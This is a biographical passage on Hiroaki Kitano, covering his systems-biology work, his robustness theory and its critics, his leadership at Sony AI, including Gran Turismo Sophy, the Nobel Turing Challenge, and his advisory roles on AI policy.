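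*Systems Biology* (Kitano, 2002), a short review in *Science*, set out the wider programme. Kitano compared a list of genes and proteins to a list of an aeroplane's parts, which is useful but doesn't explain how the aeroplane flies. He compared even a complete diagram of their connections to a road map, and argued that biologists also need to know how the traffic changes, why it forms patterns and how to control it.

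Kitano wanted biologists to understand a system's structure, its behaviour over time, how to control it and how to design one with chosen properties. In the research cycle he proposed, researchers turn competing explanations into computer models and reject or change any that conflict with known facts. They then look for predictions on which the remaining models disagree, and carry out experiments that can eliminate some of those models. Onami's test of the pushing model against the pulling model followed this pattern.

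Kitano knew that many measurements were too inaccurate or too slow, and that a statistical link between two genes did not show that one controlled the other. He still hoped that models would predict the side effects of drugs, and thought American regulators might one day require simulations, just as tall buildings must undergo earthquake analysis. Since 2022 American law has explicitly let drug companies use computer models in place of some animal tests, but it does not generally require simulation.

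### Robustness and its price

Robustness, a system's ability to keep working when it is disturbed, was central to Kitano's theory. It differs from staying the same, because a system can withstand a disturbance by changing its state completely. A tardigrade, a microscopic animal, survives drying out, for example, by almost shutting down its metabolism.

In the 2002 review Kitano listed four sources of robustness that engineers and organisms share. Feedback corrects errors, spare parts take over from broken ones, modules stop a failure from spreading, and some structures are stable whatever the exact speeds of their reactions. In *Biological robustness* (2004) he described trade-offs between robustness, fragility, performance and the resources a system needs. A modern airliner with electronic controls copes with turbulence and most broken components, but a total power failure is disastrous.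 The Wright brothers' aeroplane was much less robust in general, but it had no electrical system, so a power failure could not affect it.

Kitano applied the idea to disease. He suggested that human bodies evolved to cope with hunger and infection, which leaves them fragile when food is plentiful and people move little. A tumour is robust because its cells vary, so some are likely to survive any one drug. He hoped doctors could find the weak points that came with this robustness.

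Much of the underlying theory came from John Doyle, an engineer who led the Caltech side of the project. Doyle and Jean Carlson had shown that systems tuned to withstand expected disturbances can become extremely fragile to unexpected ones. Kitano applied the idea widely in biology and medicine and tried to turn it into a general theory.

### The 2007 formula

In 2007 Kitano proposed a measure of robustness:

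R = ∫ ψ(p) · D(p) dp

Here p is a disturbance, ψ(p) is its probability, and D(p) is how well the system performs under it compared with normal. If a cell's energy production falls by 20%, D is 0.8. If performance falls below a chosen minimum, D is zero. The integral covers every disturbance under consideration, and becomes a sum when there is only a short list of them.

Suppose that only two disturbances can happen, one common and one rare:

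| | Common (probability 0.95) | Rare (probability 0.05) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| System 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 |

System 1 has the higher score although it fails completely under the rare disturbance. If failure means death, an organism might do better with System 2. The ranking also depends on the probabilities. If the disturbances were equally likely, System 1 would score 0.5 and System 2 would still score 0.8.

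Kitano also suspected that robustness might be conserved. If every possible disturbance counted equally, a system retuned to resist some of them would lose as much robustness to others as it gained. He took the idea from a theorem about feedback circuits, in which lower sensitivity at some frequencies means higher sensitivity at others. The robustness formula does not imply conservation, as the unequal scores of 0.5 and 0.8 show, so the claim needs separate evidence from real systems.

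### Can anyone test it?

The main difficulty is choosing the disturbances. Lesne (2008) argued in *Robustness* that the term's meaning depends heavily on the kind of disturbance a system is supposed to withstand. Nobody can list everything that might happen to a cell, let alone give each event a probability, so two researchers could apply the formula correctly to the same cell and get different answers.

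*Control of primary metabolism by a virulence regulatory network promotes robustness*, a 2018 paper on a plant pathogen, instead measures robustness as the share of disturbances under which a trait stays above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, System 2 in the example scores 1 and System 1 scores 0.5, which reverses their ranking under Kitano's weights.

Researchers have nevertheless found the formula useful. *Evolving Robust Gene Regulatory Networks* uses it to search for gene circuits that keep oscillating or switching when conditions vary. In *Robustness Analysis of Stochastic Biochemical Systems*, Česka, Šafránek and colleagues (2014) adapted it to cells that contain so few copies of a molecule that chance matters. Their method gives guaranteed upper and lower limits but requires very heavy computing. Researchers in such studies usually calculate D by simulating a model, so the score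 applies to the cell only if the model is accurate.

Kitano's group developed the "genetic tug-of-war" method to measure one kind of robustness in living cells. It measures how many extra copies of a gene a yeast cell can carry before it stops growing properly. Its results are much firmer evidence than a simulation, though they cover only one kind of disturbance.

Kitano later weakened the claim about trade-offs. In *Violations of robustness trade-offs* (2010), he argued that they may hold only in sufficiently optimised systems, because a poorly designed system can improve in one respect without losing in another. That is sensible, but it makes the theory harder to disprove. If a cell becomes more robust with no apparent loss elsewhere, a defender can say it had not been fully optimised. A fair test would need a way to measure optimisation beforehand.

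### After ERATO

JST's final evaluation, *北野共生プロジェクト事後評価報告書* (2004), called the founding of systems biology a brilliant success for ERATO. It also judged that the biological results were not overwhelming, since five years is short for biology and Kitano's background in the subject was not necessarily sufficient. It found that the robotics group had not fully met its original aims and that the theory of robustness was still at an early stage. The project produced more than 300 publications, including 34 journal papers, and received about 430 items of media coverage.

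The five-year successor project, under JST's SORST programme, continued only the biology research. The reviewers who later evaluated it all praised its influence on the field, but some were uneasy about how little experimental proof there was. Uses in cancer treatment remained distant. The reviewers attributed much of this to a shortage of suitable measurements, which held back systems biology everywhere.

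Kitano also founded the non-profit Systems Biology Institute in Tokyo in 2000 as a more permanent base for developing the field. In 2002 it shared an address with the ERATO project. Public grants paid for much of the work connected with the institute. NEDO, a Japanese agency that funds industrial technology, supported the standardisation of SBML from 2002 to 2005 and of a matching system of diagrams from 2005 to 2008.

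At OIST he led the Open Biology Unit, later renamed the Integrated Open Systems Unit. It worked mainly on software and on detailed maps of reactions in cells. He also headed a disease-modelling laboratory at RIKEN, a large Japanese national research institute.

### Did Kitano pioneer systems biology?

Kitano was one of several people who used the term "systems biology" in the late 1990s. He used it in talks from about 1997 and in a paper in spring 1998. The American biologist Leroy Hood used it in a conference talk at almost the same time, and co-founded the Institute for Systems Biology in Seattle in 2000. According to JST's background document, Kitano's activity later became dominant, but JST had funded that activity and prepared the document for a review of it. The term goes back at least to the 1960s, and Kitano's 2002 review traces the wish to understand organisms as systems to Norbert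 Wiener in the 1940s.

Masaru Tomita, who had worked with Kitano on speech translation at Carnegie Mellon, also has a strong claim. He started the E-Cell project at Keio University in 1996, before ERATO funded Kitano, and his team built a simulated cell with 127 genes. Tomita was later one of JST's mid-term evaluators of Kitano's project.

Hood had more experience producing biological data, and Tomita had a working model of a whole simple cell earlier. Kitano did more than either to give the field common tools and a regular meeting, the International Conference on Systems Biology, which he launched in Tokyo in 2000 and which became an annual event. Sony CSL's statement that he "helped pioneer" systems biology is fair, but the claim that he "pioneered" it leaves out too many other people.

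## Sony AI, the post of CTO and advice on AI

Kitano's rise in management began at Sony CSL, where he succeeded Mario Tokoro as president in 2011. The company is small and lets its researchers choose unusual subjects, a freedom Kitano had used to turn from translation to biology. According to Sony CSL's *Corporate Data*, its laboratories in Tokyo, Paris, Kyoto and Rome study subjects including ecosystems, urban planning and ways to extend human abilities. In the jobs Kitano took on from 2019, the research also had to be useful to Sony's businesses.

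### Sony AI

Sony announced Sony AI, an organisation for fundamental AI research, on 20 November 2019 and made it a separate company the following April. It had offices in Japan, Europe and the United States. Kitano was named global head, and Peter Stone of the University of Texas was named head of the American office (Sony AI, 2019). Stone was an expert on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Like Kitano, he had won the Computers and Thought Award and led RoboCup.

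Sony AI's official mission was to "unleash human imagination and creativity with AI". It started with three large projects, on games, image sensors and cooking. The first two served businesses in which Sony was already strong. Cooking was a new field for Sony, and Sony AI (2020) planned an app that invents recipes and a robot that helps chefs. It also did smaller-scale research on other subjects, including AI ethics.

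### How Gran Turismo Sophy learned to race

The games project produced Sony AI's first major result, a program called Gran Turismo Sophy that races cars in the PlayStation game *Gran Turismo*. The game models tyre grip and air resistance in detail, so a driver has to control the car at the edge of a skid while racing against opponents.

Ten times a second, Sophy's neural network received the car's speed and other measurements, the shape of the track ahead and the positions of nearby cars, then chose how far to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake. The program earned points for progress along the track and for overtaking, and lost points for leaving the track, hitting walls or colliding with other cars. A second network, which the team used only in training, learned to predict how many points each choice would lead to. The first network gradually shifted towards the choices predicted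 to earn more points.

The game runs only on PlayStation consoles and in real time, so the team used up to 20 consoles at once for each training run. Within a few hours of training, Sophy could get round a track. After a day or two it was faster than about 95% of the human players in a comparison group, and it then took more than a week to cut the last few tenths of a second from its lap times.

Sophy needed extra training to race against others. A car close behind another meets less air resistance, and its driver can use the extra speed to pull out and pass. A program that practises alone never gets this chance, and one that practises in ordinary races may get it only rarely, so the team started some practice sessions with the cars already in position for such a move. The penalty for collisions was also hard to set, because a harsh one made Sophy too timid and a mild one made it too aggressive.

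In 2021, four Sophy cars competed in two contests against four of the world's best human players. Each contest had three races, and the last race counted double.

| Contest | Sophy | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2021 | 70 | 86 |
| 21 October 2021 | 104 | 52 |

Between the contests, the team enlarged the network, adjusted the points and gave Sophy a better mix of practice opponents. Sophy clearly won the second contest, but it had some advantages. It received exact positions and speeds from the game instead of watching a screen, and it reacted in a few hundredths of a second, while people need about a fifth of a second. The team also trained a separate version for each combination of car and track, so a human champion was still far more adaptable.

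Kitano is the last of more than twenty authors on the 2022 *Nature* paper about Sophy, a position that often goes to the head of an organisation. Peter Wurman, the first author, managed the project. Sony AI attributes Sophy's success to a partnership with Polyphony Digital, the Sony studio that makes *Gran Turismo*, and Sony Interactive Entertainment, which runs PlayStation. Kitano probably contributed mainly by building and leading the organisation that made Sophy possible, and there is little reason to credit him with the training method. Since 2023 players have been able to race against Sophy in *Gran Turismo 7*.

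### Chief technology officer

Kitano became CTO in April 2022. His predecessor, Toru Katsumoto, had held the post only since December 2020, according to a profile by TDK, an electronics company where Katsumoto is now a director. As CTO, Kitano oversaw research and development across Sony's electronics, semiconductor and entertainment businesses, according to SIGGRAPH Asia. He also continued to run Sony CSL.

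He presented his strategy on 6 December 2022. The Japanese news site drone.jp (2022) reported that he chose sensing, AI and digital virtual spaces as the most important fields and wanted to link them. Sensors would record the real world, and AI would learn from both real and virtual worlds and improve what Sony could do in each. He also announced, a week after the release of ChatGPT, that Sony would begin to develop large AI models.

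The strategy came with a reorganisation:

- Sony Research, a new company built around Sony AI, would do the riskiest research and lead the work on large models.
- A Technology Infrastructure Center would develop technology that the whole group could use.
- A "research sales" unit would find uses for inventions that did not fit any existing Sony business.
- Projects that mattered to only one business would move from the central laboratories to that business.

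The last change should get research into products faster, since the people who pay for a project also decide how to use it. But a business under pressure may cut work that will not pay off soon. Sony Research partly guards against this by keeping long-term work in a separate company. Sony AI's *Sony Establishes Sony Research to Undertake Unprecedented Disruptive Research* (2023) records that Sony Research opened in April 2023 with Kitano as its head. He said it would help turn Sony into a company driven by AI and data.

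It is hard to judge how well this worked, because Sony's releases describe the plan and research often takes longer to reach customers than the three years Kitano had. For example, Sony (2026) describes how engineers used its sound separation technology to split the single soundtracks of *Lawrence of Arabia* and *Gandhi* and remix them in surround sound. Sony had begun using deep learning for sound separation in 2013, nine years before Kitano became CTO.

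### The handover in 2025

On 1 April 2025, Hiroki Totoki became Sony's chief executive and Kitano became Chief Technology Fellow. Sony (2025) lists no CTO among the new senior managers. Tsuyoshi Kodera, the chief digital officer, took charge of research and development, technology strategy and quality management. Yoshinori Matsumoto, who ranks below him, was given responsibility for some of the same areas. Kodera has also replaced Kitano as president of Sony Research, as Sony Research's *Pioneering the Future of Creation* shows.

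Sony said it was changing its management structure to make responsibilities clearer, and in its stock exchange filing it cited long-term growth as the reason for the new leadership. It gave no reason specific to Kitano. The list of executives describes the duties of almost everyone else but gives none for the Chief Technology Fellow, so the post looks like a senior advisory one without a department. Kitano is still president of Sony CSL, so he runs a laboratory, but he no longer directs research for the whole group.

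Sony AI has produced two prominent results since then. In November 2025 it published FHIBE, a collection of more than 10,000 photographs for testing whether computer vision systems work equally well for different groups of people. Everyone photographed had consented, which is unusual for such collections. In April 2026 it published results for Ace, a table tennis robot that a year earlier had won three of five matches against elite players but lost both of its matches against professionals. Both projects started while Kitano was in charge, but other people led them.

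### The Nobel Turing Challenge

Separately from his work for Sony's businesses, Kitano has proposed building an AI that makes Nobel-worthy discoveries by 2050. He proposed it for biology and medicine in 2016, then widened it to science in general in 2021 and named it the Nobel Turing Challenge. "Turing" refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human. In slides published by the National Academies, Kitano wrote that the AI should win the prize without the Nobel committee noticing that it is an AI.

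OIST's *When robots become researchers* reports Kitano's view that the limits of human scientists greatly reduce the number of breakthroughs. Biologists publish far more papers than anyone can read, and the papers leave out details or describe them ambiguously. Readers also tend to notice what they expect, so they may dismiss a rare but correct result that contradicts the usual view. Kitano thought that discovery still depended too much on luck and intuition, and compared it to a cottage industry.

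He proposed that a machine should generate and test hypotheses on a huge scale. It would extract claims from papers and databases, including claims that conflict. It would then work out possible hypotheses, discard those that known facts rule out, and have robots test the rest. It would add the results to its store of knowledge and repeat the cycle. This is the research cycle he had recommended for systems biology, but with far less human involvement. The proposal also builds on his 1993 argument that large amounts of computing and data can replace a lot of human cleverness.

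Some of the parts already existed. Kitano's slides describe software that reads papers and reconstructs networks of reactions in cells. His colleagues compared these networks with a map experts had drawn by hand. Ross King, who helps organise the challenge, had built a robot called Adam that carried out the whole cycle on a small scale. In 2009 King's group reported that Adam had proposed which yeast genes were responsible for certain reactions and tested its proposals by growing yeast without those genes.

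#### Is it enough to test everything?

One could object that testing hypotheses is not the hardest part of science. Scientists also have to choose questions that matter and understand the answers, and a machine that produced millions of true but trivial facts would not deserve a Nobel Prize.

Kitano replies that people need to choose questions carefully because they can investigate so few. If a machine could explore nearly all the possibilities, it would not have to pick out the valuable ones in advance. It might also find important results that no human would have thought worth looking for, much as Go programs found strong moves that experts had long dismissed.

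This is a good answer when there are few enough possibilities to test, but in biology there are often too many. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make roughly 200 million pairs. A laboratory that could run a million experiments a day would test every pair in 200 days, but it would need more than 3,600 years to test the roughly 1.3 trillion groups of three. The machine would have to decide what to try first, which brings back the problem of choosing good questions. Computer models could narrow the list, but only as far as they are reliable.

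His reply is also a weaker answer to the point about understanding. The Turing part of the challenge helps somewhat, because a system that has to convince a prize committee must explain why its discovery matters. But other scientists cannot always build on an explanation that persuades a committee.

#### How close AI has come

In 2024 half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, a program that predicts protein structures. The award supports Kitano's view that AI can contribute to Nobel-level discoveries. AlphaFold falls short of his goal, because the committee knew who it was rewarding, and people chose the problem and designed the system.

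By late 2026 AI had solved major open problems in mathematics. Systems trained on existing human knowledge can evidently produce new insights, which many researchers had doubted, according to Scientific American. Discovery is easier to automate in mathematics than in biology, however, because a computer can check a proof in full. In biology a person or machine has to run the experiment, which may take months and still give an unclear result.

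King told the magazine that AI would almost certainly become good enough to win Nobel Prizes, and that the question was whether this would take 10 years or 50. Kitano's date of 2050, which looked bold in 2016, now looks cautious, at least for the discovery itself. It could take longer for an AI to meet the stricter test of choosing the problem, running the research and explaining it without much human help.

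Kitano has widely promoted the use of AI to automate scientific discovery. He co-wrote *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (2023) with Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, and gave a talk called "Let AI Be a Scientist" at TED AI Vienna in 2025. In *Proposals from Visionary Council*, he, Kobayashi and colleagues put forward "automation of scientific discovery" as a priority for Moonshot, a Japanese government research programme. Moonshot later adopted a similar aim for 2050 as part of its goal for AI and robots, so the proposal probably had some effect.

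Hakken, a Sony system reported in September 2026, uses published papers to predict undiscovered scientific relations. It closely resembles the hypothesis-generating half of Kitano's plan, but it is unclear whether he was involved.

### Advisory seats

Kitano has advised several governments and international bodies on AI. His recent biographies list the first three positions below. The other three have ended or have probably ended.

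| Body | His membership | What the body produced |
|---|---|---|
| OECD Expert Group on AI Futures | By 2024 to the present | A 2024 report on ten possible benefits of AI, ten risks and ten policy priorities |
| Japan's AI Strategy Council and the panel that followed it | May 2023 to the present | An interim report that led to Japan's AI Act of 2025, then advice on the first national AI plan |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Start date unclear, to the present | Guides to evaluating AI systems and to testing them by simulated attack |
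| Singapore's Advisory Council on the Ethical Use of AI and Data | Before 2022 to 2025 | Advice to the government, which published a voluntary framework for companies in 2019 |
| UN AI Advisory Body | October 2023 to September 2024 | *Governing AI for Humanity*, which called for an international scientific panel on AI |
| Advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report | 2024, end date unclear | Comments on a review of the evidence about AI risks, which independent experts wrote |

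In 2025, the UN General Assembly agreed to create the scientific panel. Kitano's second term on the Singapore council was due to end the same year, according to Sony AI (2022).

His role at Japan's AI Safety Institute is less certain. Sony CSL calls him a member, while the World Economic Forum calls him an adviser. Both still mention the AI Strategy Council, although a new expert panel, on which Kitano also sits, seems to have taken over its work in September 2025.

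The Strategy Council had the clearest effect on law. The Japanese Cabinet Office's *第1回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023) records that Kitano attended the council's first meeting. He also attended the December 2024 meeting that approved the draft interim report. The draft recommended that the government rely on existing laws where possible, avoid rules that would hold back innovation, issue guidelines, and investigate serious abuses. Parliament passed the AI Act in May 2025.

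It is impossible to say how much of this came from Kitano, because the minutes of the December meeting, published by Japan's Cabinet Office as *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), give the members' comments without names. He also had an interest in the outcome, since he ran Sony Research at the time and Sony develops and uses AI. Such interests are common on these panels, which invite people from companies for their expertise, and the OECD openly classes him as a business representative.

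### What he has said about AI risk

Kitano has made few published statements about AI safety and regulation, considering how many of these bodies he has joined. In English he has mostly discussed what AI could achieve. Asked in SGInnovate's *Deep Tech Summit 2021 Spotlight* (2021) about AI's greatest impact on society, he named human creativity and imagination. When he was reappointed in Singapore, he said he looked forward to giving practical guidance on trustworthy AI, but that statement is too general to show what rules he would support.

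His most specific remarks appear in the Cabinet Office's Japanese-language summaries of two meetings of the new expert panel. At the September 2025 meeting, he said that some Silicon Valley companies intended AI and robots to make work optional. He thought Japan should plan for such a future, perhaps one in which AI and robots produce about 30% of GDP by themselves. He wanted the country to ask how AI could strengthen the fields where Japan was already strong, rather than where to use AI.

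In November 2025 he warned that young people, who now talk to AI every day, could be affected psychologically if it suddenly refused to answer. He added that such opaque behaviour made AI less reliable for industry, and called for systems to guarantee quality. Yuko Harayama, another panel member, was more worried about people becoming dependent on AI or AI manipulating their emotions. Her concern is compatible with his, since a sudden refusal does most harm to somebody who depends on the system.

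Kitano's other main worry was national power. He said that AI for science was becoming a contest in which the leading country could take all the gains, and that the result would determine a nation's strength. Harayama objected, arguing that the aim should be for science to win, with Japan contributing. Her objection has some force, because countries can share published discoveries. Kitano's view is more convincing for results that companies keep secret or patent, and for the automated laboratories that produce them.

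He also discussed "sovereign AI", AI that a country controls itself. He thought such AI needed more than a good command of Japanese, because many Japanese companies operate worldwide. He wanted Japan to lead an international network of countries with such systems, and he called for clearer thinking about the security of AI as national infrastructure. He took no position in either summary on whether advanced AI could escape human control, or on whether governments should license or pause its development.
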